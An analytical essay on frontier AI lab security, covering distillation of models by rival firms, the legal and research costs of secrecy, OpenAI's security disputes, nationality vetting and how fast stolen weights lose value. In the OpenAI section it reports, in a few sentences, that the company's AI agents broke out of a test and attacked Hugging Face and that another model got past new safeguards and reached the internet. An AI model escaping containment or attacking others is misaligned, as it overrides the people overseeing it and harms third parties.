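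On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the advisory accused the six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

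The agencies also call distillation legitimate in research, so they agree with the ministry about the technique but disagree about how the six companies used it. No memo, cable or advisory makes distillation a crime. In November the Commerce Department introduced a binding rule that requires licences for supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from overseas data centres. The rule restricts chips rather than distillation, but a company needs chips to train on the answers it has collected.

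### Defences when the product is the channel

Barriers inside a lab don't prevent distillation, because the rival collects answers that the lab sells. Even strict limits on outgoing data don't help. RAND's level 4 example would let 100 gigabytes a year leave an installation holding a 2-terabyte model, and sixteen billion tokens, at about four characters each, take up only 64 gigabytes. The lab can only decide whom to serve and how much to show them.

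The obvious first step against distillation is to check accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but commercial proxy services resell it there. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which distillers had often exploited.

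Labs also look for patterns across accounts. A single request to act as an expert data analyst is innocent, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts are suspicious. OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and both companies share warning signs with other providers. Mistakes are hard to avoid at this scale. With 100 million customers, a detector that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would flag 10,000 innocent people.

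Hiding a model's reasoning keeps some of the most useful training material from rivals. With its GPT-6.2 models, released in November, OpenAI tied encrypted reasoning to the conversation that produced it and stopped older models from reading it. In OpenAI's own automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower rate, a million attempts would still yield 2,000 pieces of reasoning, unless OpenAI banned the accounts first. Hiding the reasoning also prevents customers from checking the steps behind an answer.

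A lab could instead alter its answers. The US agencies recommend targeted changes when a provider suspects malicious distillation, and researchers are looking for ways to make a model's reasoning less useful for training another model without making the original model's answers worse. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation might get a worse product and never learn why.

Defences against distillation may be having some effect. Unnamed people familiar with the companies told Reuters that these safeguards had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model and had slowed Moonshot's development. One of them said Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to use. Moonshot has not confirmed this account. If it is accurate, stronger defences at one lab work partly by diverting distillers to its competitors' models.

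### Theft, breach of contract or imitation?

Google calls distillation of its Gemini models intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. American law doesn't clearly support that description. A lab can hardly claim that an answer it sells to any customer is a trade secret, and trade-secret law allows reverse engineering. Copyright offers little help, because the US Copyright Office doesn't register AI-generated material that lacks enough human authorship, and OpenAI's terms assign any rights in an answer to the customer.

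A lab has a better argument that its hidden reasoning is a trade secret, since it encrypts that reasoning and withholds it from customers. Federal trade-secrets law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, and opening accounts under false identities might qualify. The scale of the copying could matter too. In 2020 a federal appeals court in Atlanta held that mass collection of insurance quotes from a public website could amount to improperly taking the database behind them, even though anyone could ask for a single quote. It's uncertain whether another court would extend that reasoning to a language model.

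A lab's simplest legal claim is breach of contract. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, says that adversarial distillation often violates the developer's terms of use. OpenAI's terms, for example, bar customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models. But a lab that sued would have to prove who was behind the accounts, show what the breach cost it and collect damages, perhaps from a company in China. Someone who trains on answers that a customer posted online may never have agreed to the terms.

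Another objection is that labs built their own models from other people's work without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The judge had ruled that training on books could be lawful fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Labs defend training on public text as a form of learning, and a rival that trains on a model's answers can make the same argument.

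The objection is strongest against labs that treat all imitation as theft, and weaker against complaints that a distiller used false identities or tried to recover reasoning a lab had hidden. Those acts can be wrong even if learning from a model's answers is acceptable. A lab could also argue that distillation copies a product to compete with it directly, whereas a book's author doesn't sell a chatbot. Many authors and publishers would reply that chatbots compete with them too, and that some of their websites had terms against automated copying long before the labs wrote similar terms.

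## What does stricter secrecy cost?

Defences against distillation can inconvenience honest customers. Barriers inside a lab have a similar drawback, because most of the people they stop are colleagues with a good reason to ask for the information.

### How barriers slow research

RAND's Dr Chen can look up another team's recipe herself at level 1, but at level 4 she has to wait for an approved summary. If each summary takes two working days longer than looking up the recipe, and her project needs ten of them, each depending on the one before, the project will finish about a month late. Chen can do other work while she waits, but that doesn't shorten the delay. At the past rate of progress, a lab whose methods are a month behind needs about 9 per cent more computation than its rivals to get the same result.

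Compartments also make it harder to combine ideas. Suppose a lab has 60 useful techniques and wants to know which of the 1,770 possible pairs work well together. A researcher who can read everything might think of any pair. If the lab divides the techniques equally among six compartments that share no staff, only 270 pairs fall within a single compartment, and no researcher sees both techniques in any of the other 85 per cent. Most pairs are probably useless, and research leaders with wider access may spot some of the good ones. Still, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call level 5's ban on working in two top compartments at once "particularly challenging", because AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas.

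A lab can also repeat work without noticing. If one team finds that a method fails and records this only in its own compartment, the next team doesn't know that anyone has tried it. Managers could circulate a list of failed experiments, but that list would be valuable to a rival.

### What the strictest levels ask of staff

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the first two levels of insight security place little burden on a lab. Level 3 imposes noticeable constraints, though defence contractors already work under similar ones. Levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole organisation operates.

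At level 4, a researcher would leave her phone outside the secure area, work without Wi-Fi, be searched on her way out and need approval for trips abroad. If she had high-level access, she would also have to take holidays at set times, so that a stand-in might notice any misuse. At level 5, she couldn't do any sensitive work from home and might have to live on or next to the site. The lab would keep its most sensitive compartments in isolated, fortified buildings and admit only staff with a government clearance or an equivalent. It would make no exceptions to the strictest rules, even to repair a failed system. Building such facilities and vetting staff can take years, so a lab would have to start well before it needs level 5.

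The RAND team's experts argued about these measures more than about the basic ones. They generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the price for a particular organisation.

People can agree on this much and still reach opposite conclusions, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lab spends $5 billion a year on research, and level 4 would slow that research by 10 per cent, losing $500 million worth of work a year, but would also cut the yearly chance of a serious theft from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. If a theft would cost $2 billion, level 4 saves an average of $400 million a year, which is less than the value of the lost work. If a theft would cost $5 billion, the average saving rises to $1 billion, which is more. Someone thinking about national security will count harms that a lab's finance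 director leaves out, and so will favour stricter rules.

RAND did not measure how much any of its security levels slows research. AI researchers, who would have to work under these rules, had little say in the discussion.

### What the Manhattan Project lost and gained

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report from 29 September 2026, quotes Mohan Pedhapati, one of the Hacktron researchers who broke into OpenAI, asking, "Why are you using Slack to build your nuclear Manhattan projects?" The original Manhattan Project is the best-known example of compartmented research, and its record is mixed.

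General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted people to know only what their jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, persuaded him to relax the rule there. Scientists with the right badge could discuss the main problems at a regular colloquium, whatever their speciality.

Elsewhere the rule was stricter, and the physicist Richard Feynman later described one result. The Army had told staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, very little about how a bomb works. They didn't know that uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction in much smaller quantities than a bomb needs, so they stored some of it in dangerous ways. Los Alamos had to send Feynman to explain the danger.

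Feynman said that young soldiers at Los Alamos ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and finished three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. He credited their new enthusiasm, but they had also worked out how to run several problems at once, so knowing the purpose probably explains only part of the gain.

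The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the atomic bomb by about eighteen months. That is one participant's estimate, and he had quarrelled with Groves about secrecy throughout the project. The project still produced a bomb within about three years, but it had an enormous budget that let it pursue several methods at once.

The compartments did not keep the design from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed it. The laboratory's relative openness may have helped him. But another Soviet agent, George Koval, had access to much of Oak Ridge because his job was to monitor radiation there. Safety staff have to cross compartments to do their work, so a lab can't fully seal every compartment without becoming less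 safe. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, though it might have saved more under looser rules.

The economist Daniel Gross studied a larger set of wartime secrets, more than 11,000 patent applications that the US government ordered inventors to keep quiet. In a 2023 paper, he found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view but also led to fewer later inventions that built on it. The companies involved shifted their patenting to other fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. His evidence concerns secrecy towards the outside world and is less informative about secrecy between colleagues.

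### The case for openness

People who favour an open research culture make two main arguments: it attracts good researchers, and it helps them find mistakes.

In 2004 the economist Scott Stern tested something close to the first argument by comparing the job offers that individual biologists had received from different employers. Offers that let them publish came with salaries about 25 per cent lower. If AI researchers also value publishing, a lab that forbids it has to pay more or settle for people who care less about scientific recognition. AI salaries have since risen so much that some researchers may willingly give up publishing for the money.

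The history of scaling laws, the formulas that labs use to plan training runs, supports the second argument. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published formulas for dividing a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. Two years later, DeepMind published experiments suggesting that these formulas favoured models that were too large. Its 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat its earlier 280-billion-parameter model, trained with about the same amount of computation. In 2024 outside researchers reconstructed the data from DeepMind's charts and found an error in one of DeepMind's three estimates.

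If OpenAI had kept its formulas secret, its staff might have gone on training oversized models until one of them noticed the error. But by publishing its correction, DeepMind also showed every competitor how to get more from its chips. A lab can avoid some of this problem by publishing little while letting its own researchers criticise each other's work freely, much as Los Alamos did. It would still lose the scrutiny that outsiders give published work, and letting more staff check a result increases the number who can leak it.

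### Speed against security at OpenAI

The argument has been fiercest at OpenAI, where employees have told their managers for years that the company takes too much risk. NDTV reports that employees who complained before ChatGPT's launch thought outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about the company's technology.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo about Chinese espionage made the same complaint, and it became part of a dispute about why he lost his job. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. In a podcast that June, he said the company had formally warned him for sharing the memo with board members. He also said human resources had called his worry about the Chinese Communist Party racist and unconstructive. The blogger Zvi writes in *OpenAI #8* that neither word made sense. Aschenbrenner said the company later told him explicitly that the memo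 was a major reason for his dismissal.

NDTV reported at the time that OpenAI said the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, were not why he left. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that the company accused him of sharing a document containing sensitive information. He admits sending a document to outside researchers, but says it wasn't sensitive, that colleagues often sought outside comments this way, and that he had taken precautions.

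Outsiders can't check the two accounts against the warning or the document. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a real complaint about a leak while its managers also resent the employee for going over their heads. A lab that enforces secrecy strictly can easily make such a complaint, because almost anyone who seeks outside advice can be accused of revealing something. Colleagues who watched the case may have decided to keep their worries to themselves.

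Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that because of competition between labs, leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even when the threat comes from America's greatest adversaries. His post gives no example of a decision that they got wrong.

The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that staff were not properly monitoring the newest models during testing. They sent the email months before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The executives replied that the tests had to run as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees told the newspaper that the company added no new security measures. Staff also said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily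 decisions about security, while chief executive Sam Altman was not closely involved.

Although these warnings were about models getting out and Aschenbrenner's was about spies, monitoring and isolation help with both problems. These measures take time that a lab could spend on its next release. The newspaper saw the messages, which makes its account stronger than one based on memories alone. The article acknowledges that the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright.

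Outside researchers described a similar attitude. Stuckey told Hacktron it was "pretty sad" that the firm had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, said his report of a serious flaw in September languished until he contacted people he knew at OpenAI. The company then fixed it and paid $500.

OpenAI denies that it neglected security. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told The New York Times that the company takes every report seriously and had acted immediately on the flaws outsiders found, but he acknowledged "a need to move faster". Another spokesperson told Reuters that recent events showed the security programme was working.

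*Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (Centrum.cz, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved engineers to security work in August, and that they used its coding tool Codex to investigate suspected flaws, reproduce them in isolation and prepare repairs. This was probably part of the "code red" that OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes, in which more than 250 people worked across hundreds of systems.

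On 18 August OpenAI went further and slowed some of its research. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI tightened permissions and network access across its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The run restarted on 28 August. In September, after another model got past new safeguards and reached the internet, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

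Under OpenAI's new reward rules, an outsider who reports a hypothetical flaw that exposes other people's conversations might earn $171,925. Wardle received $500 for a flaw that also exposed private chats, but it was less serious because it did so only on a device that an attacker had already compromised. Even so, the difference suggests that OpenAI now values reports of flaws from outsiders much more.

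OpenAI took these steps after an attack that the whole industry heard about. They show that the company could move engineers and delay training when it chose to, which weakens the claim that competition left its leaders no choice. But they don't show that it would have done so in response to a memo.

### What outsiders don't learn

Rules that protect training methods from spies can also hide faults from people who ought to know about them. Safety researchers can't test a project they haven't heard of. Boards can be left uninformed too. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI more than a year after it happened.

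Labs can often report a problem without revealing a method. For example, a company can tell a regulator that a model escaped from a test without explaining how it trained the model. But staff who have learned to treat everything as confidential may not make that distinction, and a company worried about its reputation may prefer that they don't.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it and never to mention that they had signed. Anyone who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said he expected to give up shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. The agreements covered even criticism based on public information, so they went further than ordinary promises to protect trade secrets.

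Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause about shares and had not known of it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents that contained such clauses and had his signature on them. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that other OpenAI agreements had discouraged staff from talking to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to do so.

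Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies asked in June 2024 for a "right to warn". Their main legal point was that most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the dangers that worried the group were not illegal.

Employees who report wrongdoing or danger already have some legal protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets an employee disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further. It forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk is broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These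 employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and the largest developers must also offer a way to report anonymously inside the company.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the most serious safety risks, so an engineer who notices that too many people can read the training code may not qualify. The law doesn't protect employees for talking to journalists. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. So if a foreign government secretly copied a lab's weights, the lab might not have to report it to the state under that law.

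A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would fit Aschenbrenner's case better. It would protect employees and contractors who report security failures that could let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI technology, including by theft.

### Vetting by nationality

At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country, and labs would not routinely share them with foreign-national staff. Labs would find this very damaging. China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, according to Mint. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that in 2022 about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Many have since become citizens or permanent residents, so a rule based on citizenship would exclude fewer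 of them than suspicion based on origin would.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 are foreign nationals and 600 are Americans. Suppose also that one in 200 of the foreign nationals and one in 1,000 of the Americans would pass secrets to another state. Excluding all the foreign nationals would remove two of the 2.6 expected leakers, but it would also remove 398 honest researchers, and the lab would still need defences against leaks by Americans.

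Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, is a Chinese national, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, who denies planting the recorder at OpenAI, is Saudi. But Ahmad Abouammo, the former Twitter employee whom a jury convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia, was an American citizen, as were Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, two of the best-known Soviet spies at Los Alamos. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting dishonest insiders, told the Wall Street Journal that verifying people's identities and then trusting them can miss threats that develop later. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying files.

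American law also limits the restrictions a lab can impose on its own. Employers generally may not discriminate by national origin, or against permanent residents and refugees because of their citizenship, unless a government contract or security rule requires it. Export controls can limit which foreign staff see certain technology, but employers can apply them too broadly. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle federal claims that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

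Suspicion can also drive people away without any formal rule. The Justice Department's China Initiative ran from 2018 to 2022 and led to several failed prosecutions of academics. Yu Xie and colleagues then surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. In a 2023 paper they reported that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Participation was voluntary, so the survey may exaggerate how common these feelings were.

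The United States has lost a strategic scientist over security suspicions before. In 1950 officials withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, because they suspected him of being a communist. They held him under partial house arrest, then in 1955 let him go to China, where he led its missile development.

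### Travel limits

Chinese AI researchers also face restrictions, though reports describe different ones. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. This was guidance rather than a ban, and those who went anyway were supposed to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal secrets and that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip.

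The Information reported in March 2025 that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, kept the passports of some DeepSeek employees. This isn't evidence that every Chinese lab does the same. DeepSeek publishes detailed papers and releases model weights for anyone to download, so the restriction can't be meant to protect those. It could be meant to protect unreleased work or to make it harder for foreign companies to hire the researchers.

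Even the milder travel rules at RAND's level 4 would affect some researchers at an American lab more than others. A researcher with family in California might hardly notice them, but one whose parents live in Shanghai might need the security team's permission to visit them, and could decide to work for a competitor that doesn't require it.

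## How does the difficulty of stealing weights shape competition?

A lab that accepts slower research for the sake of security is mainly trying to delay its rivals. If they can't copy a model's weights, they have to hire the lab's researchers, imitate its products or do their own research, all of which take longer than copying a file. The lab then has the model to itself for longer and can earn back more of what it spent on training. This advantage is limited, mainly because anyone can now download models that aren't far behind the best.

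### What security adds to a lab's income

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion training a model, then earns $300 million a month after running costs until someone else offers one as good. If a free model matches it after four months, the lab has earned $1.2 billion, a profit of $200 million. If someone posts the weights online after one month, the lab has earned only $300 million, a loss of $700 million. Preventing the leak is therefore worth at most $900 million to this lab, because the free model would still appear after four months however well the lab protected its own.

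The figures above are invented, and a real lab's income doesn't stop so suddenly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it put its programming tool Claude Code on general sale in May 2025. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, still prefers Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, even though the open Chinese model Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests. They attribute this partly to the products around Fable 5, which a thief with only the weights wouldn't have.

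Other customers care more about price. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model, and in July Chinese open models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI systems. OpenRouter's rankings overstate the shift, since most people who use Claude probably don't get it there. Still, a lab's lead matters little to these customers, even if nobody steals its weights.

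### How long would stolen weights stay valuable?

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. If a thief needs one month to get a stolen model running, the model will stay ahead of free alternatives for at most about three months.

Both inputs are uncertain. The one month is an assumption, and a thief without experienced engineers or spare chips would need longer. The four-month lag depends on what counts as catching up. For each day up to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. An open model counted as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of simulated recalculations, which is a generous test. When Epoch required its best estimate of the open model's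 score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

Open models may be further behind closed ones than public tests suggest, because developers can train towards those tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores on 17 benchmarks. It estimates a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers mostly can't see. The estimate for private benchmarks could be too high if the companies that hosted the open models for testing ran them badly.

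Government testers get results in the same range. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from June 2026, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the same model 4 to 7 months behind on hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in October.

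| How researchers measured the lag | Lag | Thief's advantage after 1 month to deploy | After 3 months to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks combined, generous test | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| Many benchmarks combined, stricter test | 6 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 7–9 months | 5–7 months |
| Hacking tasks, British tests | 4–7 months | 3–6 months | 1–4 months |
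| Hacking benchmarks combined | 6–7 months | 5–6 months | 3–4 months |

The table assumes that the theft happens on the day the lab releases the model, but a thief who stole it earlier would gain more. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. A thief who copied a model that early and took a month to deploy it would be about ten months ahead of the free alternative, even if that alternative came only four months after the model's release. Labs therefore have the most to lose from the theft of models they haven't announced.

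Slow copying has the opposite effect. Copying the compressed 500-gigabyte model from the section on weights would take four months over a connection capped at about 48 kilobytes a second. By then a free model would probably be as good, so the theft would have little commercial value even if nobody noticed it. That cap is fifteen times the limit in RAND's example for level 4. A lab that worries only about losing its market can manage with weaker limits than one that worries about what a state might do with the model.

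A stolen model's age matters less to someone who wants to do harm. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that if a model could help someone do something terrible, it would be little comfort that the lab had a better one a few months later. That holds until a free model can do the same thing, after which stealing the old one adds little danger. In October, for example, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, a free model, had turned Firefox security fixes that users hadn't yet received into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

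All these estimates depend on companies continuing to release the weights of good models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Meta and Alibaba have leaned towards keeping new models closed. If the best open developers stopped publishing weights, free models would stop improving, and a stolen model would stay valuable for longer.

### What are six months of secrets worth?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that past progress increased effective computation roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a thief who is six months behind and steals everything the leader has learned in those six months multiplies their effective computation by about 1.7 (3^(6/12)).

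Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. Six months of secret progress would therefore reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.3 at the fast end of that interval, but only 1.3 at the slow end. It is also uncertain how much of the progress is really secret. If the thief would have read about or rediscovered half of it anyway, the gain at the eight-month rate falls to a factor of about 1.3.

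A 1.7-fold gain would save about $420 million on a training run that costs $1 billion. But in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho describes Chinese and open-model companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Six months' worth of stolen methods would reduce their disadvantage from tenfold to about sixfold. Leading labs also keep adding chips, which stolen methods can't supply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, or 2.2-fold in six months. The thief also has to train a new model with the methods, which Ho supposes might take three months, while the leader keeps improving.

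### What do rivals do instead?

In his essay, Ho tests the other half of the argument, that rivals who can't steal the weights must catch up by other means. He points out that a method narrows a gap in computing power only if it helps the lab with less computing power more than it helps the other. If both labs become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap is still tenfold.

By that standard, original research doesn't look promising for the poorer labs. They have talented people and a strong reason to economise, but testing ideas takes chips, and the leaders have more of them. The leaders also pay better. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

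Copying ideas works faster. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI showed with o1 that reasoning models worked, several labs had their own within months. But the leaders also learn from other companies, by reading DeepSeek's papers and hiring from smaller firms. Ho notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computation on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't let them skip the research.

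He thinks training on a leader's outputs helps poorer labs most and might shrink the gap by a factor of several, though probably not ten. He calls this a weak guess based on patchy evidence. His findings suggest that the lawful routes and the disputed one help rivals stay close to the leader but not overtake it.

It's harder to show that the difficulty of stealing weights pushes rivals towards these routes. Companies hire experts and copy products in every industry, and AI labs would do so even if weights were badly guarded. Nobody has measured how much less they would do it in that case. Better protection for weights probably has a clearer effect on spies, who may steal a lab's methods instead, so strengthening only one defence may mostly change what is stolen.

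### Who could use a stolen model?

An American competitor would have trouble profiting from stolen weights. If it sold the model openly, millions of customers could notice that it gave the same odd answers as the original. Dozens of its own engineers would have to handle the files, and any of them might later talk or change jobs. For example, the theft might save $500 million for a company worth $1 trillion, while exposure would cut the company's value by a tenth. The theft would then lose money on average if the chance of exposure was more than half a per cent.

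The company would also gain little time. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, OpenAI and Anthropic together have lately released a new model every 51 days on average, so whichever is behind usually has a new model of its own soon. The company would be most tempted to secretly use the stolen model to teach its own, then delete the stolen one. A foreign company would have less to fear from American courts, but it would face many of the same problems if it wanted American customers.

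A state could use stolen weights without having any customers. Its intelligence agency could run the model on an isolated network to find software flaws or sort intercepted messages, and the owner might never learn of it. How much the state gained would depend on how many chips it had. If one copy of the model needs 25 chips and can run 50 agents at a time, 100 hacking agents would need 50 chips, which any government could get. A hundred thousand automated researchers would need 50,000 chips, and a country under export controls would have to take those from its own companies.

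A state may also have a worse alternative to theft than a private thief does, if it wants something that no open model can do. But China, the state that American officials worry about most, has strong labs of its own. Since 2023 its models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. For China, too, stolen weights would save months rather than years, though those months could matter more at an unusual moment.

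### Does security decide who keeps the lead?

In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that security may come to decide the contest between the United States and China. He published the series in 2024, after OpenAI dismissed him. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, because a state that had been far behind could put thousands of copies to work and erase the American lead.

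The arithmetic supports him if such models arrive. At the normal pace of research, a three-month lead in methods is worth a factor of 1.3. If AI made research three times as fast, the same lead would equal nine months of progress at the normal pace, or a factor of 2.3, and the leader's next model might speed up research again. A delay that sets a rival back only a little today could then decide the competition.

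*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, describes a timeline in which China steals the leading American model in early 2027, the American government learns of it within a month, and both countries then rush to protect what they have. Dean estimated that about 1,000 employees of a leading American company had broad access to its methods and that roughly 0.5 per cent of them, or five people, were leaking to the other side, a rate he took from the Manhattan Project. The scenario drew on polls of security professionals and shows how theft might matter, but it isn't evidence that the theft will happen.

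Aschenbrenner's claim about methods is easier to check. He wrote that America's algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times the computing power. If methods improve threefold a year, a tenfold advantage takes about two years of progress that nobody else shares, and a hundredfold advantage takes more than four. A seven-month lead gives an advantage of about 1.9 times. He expected American labs to pull years ahead once they stopped publishing, but they haven't pulled that far ahead so far.

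Aschenbrenner replies that the lead is short because the secrets leak. Benchmarks can't rule that out, because a rival would catch up a few months later whether it stole a method or worked it out from public clues. The academics who rebuilt AlphaFold 2 show that public clues can be enough, but one case doesn't prove they usually are. Aschenbrenner also points to trading firms that keep their edge for years although an employee could explain it in an hour. But unlike those firms, AI labs sell a product that competitors can study.

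Cloutier and colleagues make the best case that secrecy matters little. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match an early leader in each. It took about 16 months in the first era and 8.5 in the second. In the current era, it took 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5, but six for GPT-5.2. In their account, a lab finds something new and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did.

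Another halving would bring the time to about two and a half months, less than a rival might need for a training run, so the trend can't go on much longer unless rivals discover the next advance for themselves. Other measurements don't clearly show a trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months, while the LessWrong post finds that the overall gap has grown since January 2025. Epoch's average rose from three months to four. These studies measure somewhat different things, and three eras are too few to extrapolate from.

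The case against secrecy is convincing for ordinary commercial models, where secrecy can delay competitors by roughly a few months at best. It is weaker for a model that speeds up research or that its maker hasn't released. Competitors can't study an unreleased model, so theft may be the only quick way to get it.

### Would a secure lead slow the race?

If nobody can steal a lab's lead, the lab can use some of that time for testing. Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while a lead of a month or two would leave none. Anthropic has promised to delay a model that can automate research, but only if Anthropic clearly has no close competitor, so a theft that created one could release it from the promise.

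Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this idea formally in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of ability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

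Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the other team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. That is worth doing if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of at most:

s = Δ / e

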